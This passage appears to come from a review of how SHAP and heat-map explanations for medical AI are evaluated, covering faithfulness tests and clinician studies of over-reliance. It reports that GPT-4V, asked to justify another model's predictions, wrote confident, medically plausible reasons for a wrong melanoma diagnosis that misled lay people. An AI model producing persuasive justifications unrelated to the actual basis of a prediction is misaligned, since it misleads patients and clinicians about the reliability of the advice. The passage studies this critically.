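The equivalent test for text compares highlighted words with words experts marked. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, using discharge summaries in which professional coders had marked the evidence for each billing code. They highlighted words with AttInGrad, a method that combines gradients with a language model's attention weights. In about 80% of test cases, the best model's highlights included at least one word the coders had marked, though exact matches were much rarer. That model's training had included the coders' markings, so the result is weak evidence about models trained without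 them.

### Deletion and insertion

Faithfulness tests have to involve the model. The most common is *deletion*:

1. Rank the parts of the input by importance.
2. Hide the most important part and run the model.
3. Hide the next part as well, run the model again, and continue until everything is hidden.
4. Plot the output after each step and measure the area under the curve.

A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a smaller area is better. *Insertion* starts with an empty input and restores the most important parts first, so a larger area is better. *LAYER* (2025), which applies both tests to layers of tissue in medical images, calculates the area as

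$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{d_{k-1}+d_k}{2}$$

where $K$ is the number of parts and $d_k$ is the output after $k$ steps.

In the earlier pneumonia example, SHAP ranked lung region A first, region B second and the word "fever" third. Deleting them in that order lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.25, then 0.15, then 0.10, which gives an area of 0.283. Deleting them in the reverse order lowers it to 0.60, then 0.40, then 0.10, which gives an area of 0.483. Inserting them gives an area of 0.483 in SHAP's order and 0.283 in the reverse order.

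The deletion and insertion tests check only the ranking of the features. The sampling error described in the first section cut region A's credit by more than a quarter but kept the three features in the same order, so the inaccurate values would get the same scores as the exact ones. However, an overlay uses the values themselves to set the strength of its colours.

An accurate ranking can also get a bad score when the evidence is redundant. If the model predicts pneumonia when either of two shadows is present, hiding one of them doesn't change the prediction, so the area under the deletion curve is 0.75 whichever shadow is hidden first. Deletion scores are therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same model and the same patients.

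Even that comparison depends on what replaces the hidden parts. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven heat-map methods, none of them SHAP, on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The tests used 116 samples and four ways of hiding patches. The table gives the deletion areas for three of the methods and for a random ranking.

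| Hidden patches become | Random | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| the scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| invisible to the transformer | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, looks no better than a random ranking when the hidden patches are replaced with black, but it is clearly better than random when the transformer ignores them. The black and white values were outside the range of brightness in the test scans, so the model was probably reacting to the replacement patches themselves. The order of the two best methods also changes, but this matters less because their confidence intervals overlap.

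The same scans show why a heat map's appearance is a poor guide to its faithfulness. In a malignant case shown in the paper, Grad-CAM's colours were more spread out than those of the other methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis, yet Grad-CAM was among the most faithful in the tests. The model was right only 57% of the time. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a heat map should be able to explain a bad model, but the methods might rank differently on a better one.

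SHAP also hides patches to calculate its values, which makes its deletion scores harder to interpret. If a developer uses blurring both to calculate the values and to run the deletion test, a good score shows that SHAP described the model's reaction to blurred scans, but not that the result would hold if the developer filled the hidden patches differently. A test with a different filling is more demanding, but SHAP may score poorly on it even if its values correctly describe the model's reaction to blurring. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement in its tests because the scores are sensitive to such choices.

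The size of each deletion also affects the score. *Soft-CAM* (2025) hides squares of 33 by 33 pixels, while *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which proposes a SHAP-based method for images, removes whole shapes. One step can therefore remove far more of a scan in one test than in another, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies from 2019 to 2024, found that there were still few standard protocols for evaluating explanations.

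Deleting highlighted words from a clinical note can show how many of them matter to the model. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a language model on discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether their hospital stay was long or short. They used LIME to rank the words in 20 summaries and deleted the top ten one at a time. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after three or four. Deleting random words had a weaker and more gradual effect. A display that colours ten words may therefore include six or seven that barely affect the prediction once the strongest are gone.

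Miok and colleagues also made 500 versions of an artificial note by masking random words. The model gave 86 of them a more than 75% probability of a long stay, including one that had lost most of its grammar and medical meaning. KernelSHAP has the same weakness because it also runs models on broken text.

### When the right answer is known

With real patients, nobody knows exactly what the model used, but researchers can build a task in which they do know. Jin and colleagues did this for brain tumours, and also ran a deletion test and surveyed doctors.

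Their main task was to distinguish lower-grade from high-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, in MRI scans. Each patient had four kinds of image, showing different tissue properties. A three-dimensional convolutional network graded the tumours with about 88% accuracy. The researchers tested 16 heat-map algorithms, three of them based on Shapley values: Gradient SHAP (the expected-gradients approach), Shapley Value Sampling (permutation sampling) and KernelSHAP.

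For the test with a known answer, the researchers generated artificial tumours with different shapes for the two grades. The shape always matched the correct grade in one kind of image, called T1C, but only 70% of the time in another, called FLAIR. A second network trained on these images could have learned from either kind. When the researchers made the two shapes indicate different grades, the network predicted the grade shown in T1C almost every time, so the correct highlight was the tumour in T1C. They then measured what share of each T1C heat map was inside that tumour.

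Six neurosurgery doctors (five residents and a fellow) rated how well heat maps of real scans matched their clinical judgement, a measure of plausibility. The table gives average results for seven of the algorithms. The deletion score is the improvement over deleting parts of the scan at random, so higher is better.

| Algorithm | Deletion score, real scans | Share inside the correct tumour, artificial scans | Doctors' rating (0 to 1) | Seconds per map |
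|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2,018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 194 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 341 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The best algorithm differs from column to column. Shapley Value Sampling had the second-best deletion score of all 16, but only a tenth of its colour was in the right place on the artificial scans, and it took over half an hour per map. Doctors gave their highest rating to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the scan, but it had one of the lowest shares of colour inside the correct tumour. Some of these differences may arise because the two tests used different networks and scans. Still, every algorithm put less than half of its colour in the right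 place.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SHAP. Jin and colleagues set all negative values to zero before scoring, which removed SHAP's evidence against a diagnosis. Their KernelSHAP also produced one map for all four kinds of image, so it could not show that T1C was the important one.

The doctors' ratings are weak evidence for ranking the algorithms. They came from only two scans, one the model had graded correctly and one it had graded incorrectly. The doctors also hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

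Jin and colleagues also asked whether a doctor could tell from an odd-looking map that the model was wrong. They scored how well each map marked the tumour in the kinds of image that mattered most, then compared the scores for correct and incorrect predictions. The difference was statistically significant for all three Shapley-based algorithms, but the scores overlapped so much that a doctor looking at one map would have had little chance of telling whether the prediction was correct.

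For text, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested language models that return probabilities instead of written answers. The test included 86 cases built around hidden rules, so the words that should trigger a decision were known. When either of two triggers was enough, KernelSHAP on probabilities recovered the interaction between them 57% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. On log-odds, it did so 89% to 100% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to probabilities already being close to their limit. When a rule required both triggers, the two scales performed about equally well. Planted rules are much simpler than clinical reasoning, but the result suggests that a developer's choice of scale can determine whether an explanation shows that either of two pieces of evidence would have been enough.

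### Random weights and repeated runs

Another test damages the model on purpose to see whether the heat map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers closest to the output, and drew a new heat map after each change. If the randomised network's map still looks like the original, it can't depend much on what the network learned, and may just be tracing edges in the image. In a related check, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels. According to Poolpol and colleagues' summary, some heat-map methods were insensitive to the weights or the labels.

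Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change completely and be wrong both before and after. Exact SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and the base value, so they must change if that difference does. The picture may change less than the values. For example, a ShapBPT overlay of a ruined model could still have crisp anatomical borders.

Repeatability is a separate question, and the simplest way to test it is to explain the same prediction several times. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between a reference set of SHAP values and 30 resampled sets. Cosine similarity compares the overall pattern of two lists of numbers, and 1 means the same proportions. But 0.96 may be less reassuring than it sounds, because the inaccurate estimate in the first section's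 pneumonia example has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the exact values.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, mentions eye-imaging tests in which small changes to the input made SHAP explanations much less stable. To interpret such a result, a developer needs to know how much the model's output changed, because a faithful explanation should change when the prediction does. The same applies to retrained models, as in the fever example in the previous section.

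Developers can also compare SHAP with other methods on the same text, as Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues did. They took the 20 most important words from each of five methods and divided the number of words that two lists shared by the number of different words in both lists together. The average scores for SHAP were as follows:

| SHAP compared with | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.31 |
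| Input × Gradient | 0.26 |
| Occlusion (hiding one piece at a time) | 0.25 |
| Attention × Gradient | 0.19 |

For two full lists of 20 words, a score of 0.31 means they share nine or ten words, and 0.19 means about six. A clinician could therefore see quite different highlights for the same prediction, depending on which method the developer chose. Agreement between methods doesn't directly test faithfulness, because the methods measure different things and two of them could agree on the wrong words.

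Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues suggest that disagreement between methods could warn users that a prediction is unreliable, because overlap was lowest in the category where the model performed worst. However, they compared only one abstract per category, and the model had classified all five correctly. The idea would need testing on many more texts, including ones the model got wrong.

### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

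Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether automatic scores predict what people find useful. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in absent features. The data were tables about card fraud, credit, income and maternal health, with no scans or clinical notes. Thirty-seven participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. They saw the model's risk score and, in most conditions, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short automatic reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence, and rated the clarity of the explanation if there was one.

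The table gives results for four of the versions. An odds ratio above 1 means better odds of a "clear" rating than average, or better odds of higher confidence than without an explanation.

| Absent features come from | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity, odds ratio | Confidence, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| other cases, one feature at a time | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
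| cases that resemble this one | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| cases with model outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

Of the eight versions, the one with the best deletion score was the most confusing, and the one with the best insertion score was the second most confusing. The clearest version did worse on both tests. The researchers also analysed individual cases, adjusting for case difficulty and reviewers' experience, and found no positive association between any of the automatic scores and clarity or confidence.

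No version reliably improved the accuracy of people's decisions, but three raised the odds of higher confidence by about 50% to 60%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard this as a risk of over-reliance, and recommend deletion scores for debugging models but not for predicting how people will respond. The study doesn't show whether the same is true in medicine, because its one health dataset had just six measurements per patient. A radiologist can also check a highlighted patch of lung against the scan, which is quite different from judging a bar chart about a card payment.

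## Do highlighted images help clinicians more than written explanations?

To find out whether heat maps or written explanations help clinicians more, researchers have to test both with clinicians and check their diagnoses. In one direct comparison, doctors and medical students preferred written explanations to heat maps, but made more mistakes with written explanations when the model was wrong.

### Preference, acceptance and accuracy

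Studies with clinicians measure several outcomes:

- *Preference* is which explanation people like best or rate as most useful.
- *Acceptance* is how often people give the same answer as the model.
- *Accuracy when the model is right* falls if people reject good advice.
- *Accuracy when the model is wrong* falls if people follow bad advice, which is called over-reliance.

These outcomes can favour different kinds of explanation. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about 100 X-rays and gets 80 right. In the invented figures below, doctors tend to agree with the model when it explains its answers in sentences and are more sceptical when it uses heat maps.

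| Outcome | Sentences | Heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model is right | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the model is wrong | 40% | 60% |
| Acceptance | 88% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 84% |

The two groups of doctors would look the same in a study that reported only overall accuracy, but those with sentences followed 12 of the 20 wrong answers and those with heat maps followed 8. The better display also depends on the model's accuracy. If the doctors behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 89.5% of the time with sentences and 87% with heat maps. With a model that was right 70% of the time, those figures would be 78.5% and 81%.

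Preference can differ from all of these because people usually rate an explanation without knowing the correct answer. A doctor misled by a fluent sentence supporting a wrong diagnosis may still rate it highly.

### From Grad-CAM to SHAP

Two studies compared heat maps directly with written explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used chest X-rays, and *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of skin. Both used Grad-CAM heat maps.

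Trials in which clinicians make decisions with SHAP overlays are hard to find, and papers that show such overlays often test something else. *A triple pronged approach for ulcerative colitis severity classification* compares SHAP's regions with experts' boxes on 31 images and treats the overlap as evidence that the predictions are trustworthy. This tests localisation, without anyone making a diagnosis. The paper's two overlap averages also can't both describe the same regions. The average intersection over union is 0.73 and the average Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) is 0.68, but for any two regions the Dice coefficient is at least as high as the intersection over union.

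*Explainable AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study that used LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM displays of kidney scans. The study's researchers reported that the displays could improve acceptance by clinicians, but mainly evaluated the classifier.

Even the name "SHAP overlay" can mislead. *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone* shows coloured MRI scans and describes the colours as pixel-level explanations, but also says that the SHAP values belong to pooled features. Pooling combines a pattern's values from across the scan into one number, so those SHAP values don't correspond to particular locations in it.

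Some results for Grad-CAM probably apply to ordinary SHAP overlays, because both methods colour a region without naming what is in it. A doctor who sees red over the lower left lung can't tell from the colour whether the model detected fluid, infection or collapsed lung, whereas a written explanation can name the finding. With either method, the doctor also has to decide whether a highlight in a strange place means the prediction is wrong.

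Other heat map results may not carry over to SHAP. SHAP overlays also show evidence against a diagnosis, which gives the doctor more information but also more to interpret. SHAP and heat maps can also highlight different regions for the same prediction. The chest X-ray heat maps helped most when the advice was wrong and the heat map looked wrong too. If SHAP overlays looked wrong in other cases, the benefit could grow, shrink or disappear. It seems reasonable to apply the general lessons about heat maps to SHAP, but not the exact percentages.

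Resolution is a smaller problem. Kayser and colleagues' image model divided each X-ray into 49 cells, in a 7-by-7 grid. With 5,000 runs, SHAP's Partition explainer would produce about 64 equal blocks, which is only slightly finer.

### Chest X-rays with heat maps, sentences or both

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students. They wanted people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, because such people know enough to disagree with a model but may still benefit from its help.

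Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. For each X-ray, participants received some patient information and one finding suggested by the model, such as pneumonia, and answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". Three radiologists had already judged whether the suggestions were correct, and the researchers selected cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct.

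The researchers put the conditions in random order and told participants that each one used a different AI model, although the same image classifier produced all the advice. Participants in the top fifth for accuracy earned double pay, which gave everyone a reason to concentrate until the end.

A language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports generated the explanations from the X-ray and the classifier's answer. If the classifier wrongly predicted pneumonia, the explanation was therefore also for pneumonia.

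Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when they had a written explanation, versus an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

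A 6.2-point loss in accuracy on wrong advice can easily go unnoticed in the overall result. Only 30% of the advice was wrong, so the loss lowers overall accuracy by 1.9 points. A gain of 2.7 points on the other 70% would cancel it.

After the last case, participants ranked the four versions. The table also gives the average time they spent on each X-ray.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked it first | Ranked it last | Seconds per X-ray |
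|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 1.85 | 39% | 2% | 42.8 |
| Both | 2.05 | 40% | 9% | 43.1 |
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 14% | 48% | 36.0 |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 7% | 41% | 39.6 |

Participants ranked written explanations highest on average and heat maps lowest. They also estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. However, written explanations misled participants most often.

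The study compared explanations with each other but had no condition without AI advice, so it can't show whether the model improved on what the participants would have done unaided.

### Correct explanations of wrong advice

An explanation may contain correct information even when the advice is wrong. For example, it could accurately describe a hazy patch in the left lung but wrongly attribute it to bleeding. A model can also correctly suggest pneumonia but highlight or describe the wrong part of the chest.

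The three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. This measures clinical correctness, not faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations at the median rating:

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice wrong** | Revealing: the errors warn the reader | Misleading: the correct details make the advice believable |
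| **Advice right** | Confusing: the errors cast doubt on good advice | Convincing: the details support good advice |

In the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, participants who saw both heat maps and sentences were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only sentences and 4.5 points more accurate than those who saw only heat maps. Kayser and colleagues give the gain from combining them, compared with advice without an explanation, as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another.

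In the "misleading" and "confusing" cases, heat maps lowered participants' accuracy by 4.9 points compared with advice alone. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, although that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The correctness of a written explanation made less difference to participants. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants given written explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than those given heat maps, because they were more willing to accept the advice. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was fairly correct, written explanations made participants about 10 points more likely to agree with the model than no explanation did.

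A likely reason is that an error is easier to notice on a heat map than in a sentence. If the model suggests pneumonia and the colour is over the shoulder, a doctor can see the error at a glance. The doctor has to examine the right lower lobe to find the error in "opacity in the right lower lobe may represent pneumonia". The participants' ratings fit this idea. When they correctly rejected the advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the less correct the maps were, which was not true of sentences or the two combined.

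A hospital can't show explanations only when they match the advice, because it doesn't know in advance which advice is wrong. How often they match depends on the system. Kayser and colleagues selected cases to include roughly equal numbers of explanations at each level of correctness, so their mixture was partly artificial. The combination could be more valuable than it was in this study if a system's heat maps usually looked strange when its predictions were wrong, and could be harmful if they looked sensible.

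The researchers registered their plan in advance and used a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between X-rays. After they corrected for the many comparisons they made, some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of the combination in matching cases remained.

### Skin photographs for lay people and physicians

Xu and colleagues tested four displays. One gave only the model's prediction and its confidence. The other three added a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. The researchers assigned each participant to only one display.

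In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. The model was right about ten of the photographs. Its advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change for each display in percentage points.

| Display | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
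| Grad-CAM heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the model was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. They had the best overall result because the model was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations would still do better overall than heat maps as long as the model was right more than about 60% of the time. The differences in final accuracy between displays were not statistically significant, but wrong advice caused a significantly larger loss with a written explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035).

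Lay people also had trouble recognising a poor written explanation. When the model was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation poor, people with written explanations did about 12 points better than people with heat maps. This is similar to the chest X-ray result, where people accepted correct advice despite a poor written explanation.

The written explanations applied real criteria to ambiguous cases more often than they invented visible signs, which they rarely did. For one unusual but harmless mole, the model predicted melanoma, and GPT-4V supported this by describing the two halves as different in shape. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so the reason sounded medical and was partly true. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

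In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. This was much harder than choosing between two answers, and without advice their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Advice raised this by 21.5 points overall. The prediction alone raised it the most, by 25.8 points, and written explanations raised it the least, by 17.7.

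The 8.1-point difference between prediction alone and written explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). Its 95% confidence interval ran from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4.4-point advantage. Only about 38 physicians saw each display, too few to measure the difference precisely.

*Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. In MIT's news report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe writes that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This matches the order of the averages in the preprint, but readers could easily infer that explanations harm physicians, which the preprint doesn't establish. Press reports about lay people are better supported. Columbia DBMI's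 *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% with written explanations, the same figures as the preprint.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise when the model was wrong.

Another explanation is that the physicians' unaided accuracy was too low to fall much. Suppose a physician would have diagnosed eczema, the model suggests psoriasis, and the correct answer is Lyme disease. If the physician switches to psoriasis, they have followed wrong advice, but their accuracy doesn't change. This could have happened often, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help. Lay people were right about 70% of the time without help, so their accuracy could fall much further.

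Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who seemed to depend on the model more than the physicians did. The researchers counted participants as "deferential" if they were right only on cases the model also got right. This measure depends on skill as well as deference. Given two cases that the model got wrong, a physician who ignored the model completely and got 11.5% of cases right would have a 78% chance of missing both and being counted as deferential.

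The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they received advice. Less skilled people are more likely to miss the cases that the model gets wrong, whether or not they follow its advice.

The one advantage of written explanations for physicians was that their confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49) than it did without AI (0.08). For lay people, written explanations made this match worse when the model was wrong. A physician who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis may ask for a second opinion, so better-matched confidence could be useful even if accuracy doesn't improve.

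### Who answers first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the model's advice. In the "human first" version, participants made a diagnosis and could revise it after seeing the advice. In the "AI first" version, they had the advice from the start, then reconsidered their diagnosis with the advice hidden.

Final accuracy was about the same in both versions, for lay people and for physicians. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average in the AI-first version, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for other differences between participants. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, with written explanations.

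Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to wrong advice. The idea is plausible, because someone who has already committed to a diagnosis can compare it with the model's answer. But if the groups were equal in size, each combination of display and order had about 19 physicians, so a 19-point increase amounts to three or four people. The deference measure also has the weakness described above.

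### Heat maps that reveal a biased model

A heat map could be especially useful if it showed that a model was using the wrong evidence. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

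Each participant assessed two cases without AI, three with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to receive heat maps with the advice. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heat maps highlighted bones, because bone density is a clue to age.

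Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that participants lost with the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2 points, is compatible with a moderate benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would not recover all 11 points.

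The heat map of the age model correctly showed that the model was using bones to predict a lung disease, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Participants might have taken the coloured bones for a harmless flaw in the picture, or might not have known that a model could estimate age from an X-ray. A SHAP overlay of the same model could fail for the same reasons, even if every value were exact.

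This result seems to conflict with the chest X-ray study, where poor heat maps helped people reject wrong advice. One possible reason is that Kayser and colleagues asked participants after each case how much the explanation had helped them decide whether the AI was right. That question may have trained them to check the explanation.

Other studies suggest that heat maps add little to the AI's advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review judged only eight of its included studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias.

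More favourable results can come from weaker designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster with Grad-CAM heat maps. But they had first read every scan without the heat maps, so they may have improved partly because they already knew the scans. A fairer test would have given some radiologists the heat maps on the first reading.

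Explanations have also helped dermatologists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) found that their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease, was 2.8 points higher with explainable AI than with AI that gave no explanations. An earlier paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes a system that gives its reasons in text and marks regions of the image. Dermatologists had more confidence and trust when using this system than when using ordinary AI. Such explanations are closer to a heat map with sentences than to a heat map alone.

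### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Written explanations can also differ a great deal from one another. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the others received a different kind of text from GPT-4:

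- a short answer of about 63 words, with little or no explanation;
- a list of five possible diagnoses, with a brief reason for each;
- a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis, about 189 words long.

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those given lists, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given short answers. The lists were the longest texts, so length alone doesn't explain the benefit.

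Part of the advantage came from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its answer step by step, and in 75% when it gave a short answer. If radiologists accepted the extra correct answers 90% of the time and would otherwise have missed all of those cases, the extra correct answers would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of format from the effect of correctness. Step-by-step explanations still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this restriction also removed cases where the advice made the most difference.

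They suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find the model's errors. The table gives the percentage of cases in which radiologists followed GPT-4's main diagnosis.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
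| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists over-relied on GPT-4 far less with step-by-step explanations than with lists, but there was almost no difference between step-by-step explanations and short answers, so the figures don't show that the extra reasoning helped radiologists reject wrong advice. Step-by-step explanations differed most clearly from short answers in the middle column, which covers cases where radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis even though the explanation contained errors. The over-reliance percentages also come from few cases, since GPT-4 gave only four wrong diagnoses step by step, five in short answers and seven at the top of its lists.

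The study shows that the format of a written explanation matters, but it had no heat maps, so it does not show that any written explanation is better than a highlighted image.

### Why the findings differ

The studies with written explanations gave different people different jobs:

| Participants | Their task | Model's accuracy | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and medical students | accept or reject one finding on an X-ray | 70% | model trained on radiology reports |
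| Lay people | choose between melanoma and a mole | 83% | GPT-4V, explaining another model's prediction |
| Primary care physicians | name a skin disease | about 79% | GPT-4V, explaining another model's prediction |
| Radiologists | name a disease from a description and scans | 65% to 80% | GPT-4, explaining its own diagnosis |

In the study of radiologists, Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of participants. When a model is more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their average accuracy. The same persuasive text would lower their average accuracy if they were more accurate than the model.

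Over-reliance can also be hard to detect from accuracy when the question is open, because wrong advice may only replace one wrong diagnosis with another. On a yes/no question, it can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. Expertise probably helps people reject wrong advice, but the skin studies can't separate its effect from that of the task, because lay people and physicians answered different questions.

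The written explanations also differed in how they related to the prediction. The chest X-ray model generated its sentences from the same image features that the classifier used. GPT-4V was given another model's answer about a skin photograph and generated a justification for it, so its text could make medical sense without giving any information about why that model predicted melanoma. A Grad-CAM map at least comes from the model that made the prediction. None of the studies tested whether clinicians noticed this difference.

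Finally, accuracy counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm. Most of the lay people's improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, which would spare patients unnecessary worry and appointments. If a persuasive explanation also led a few people to dismiss a melanoma, overall accuracy could still improve even though the most serious error had become more common.

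## Do SHAP charts and highlighted words help clinicians more than sentences?

Most studies that tested SHAP with clinicians used patient records or text instead of scans. Clinicians usually rated sentences, or a chart with sentences, above SHAP charts and highlighted words. They also followed a model's advice more closely when a clinical explanation came with the SHAP chart. But these studies mostly measured opinions and agreement with the model, so they can't show whether sentences lead to better decisions.

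### From highlighted words to symptoms

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, compared seven ways of presenting SHAP values for text. Their system uses transcripts of clinical interviews to predict whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. They had 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30, collected at 24 sites. The system works in four steps:

1. It matches the interviewer's questions to a standard list and cuts the transcript into 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt.
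2. A language model, Mistral-7B, rewrites each piece as a summary in the third person.
3. A classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, labels each summary "high risk" or "healthy". The majority decides the label for the whole transcript.
4. SHAP gives each token in the summaries a value for its effect on the classifier.

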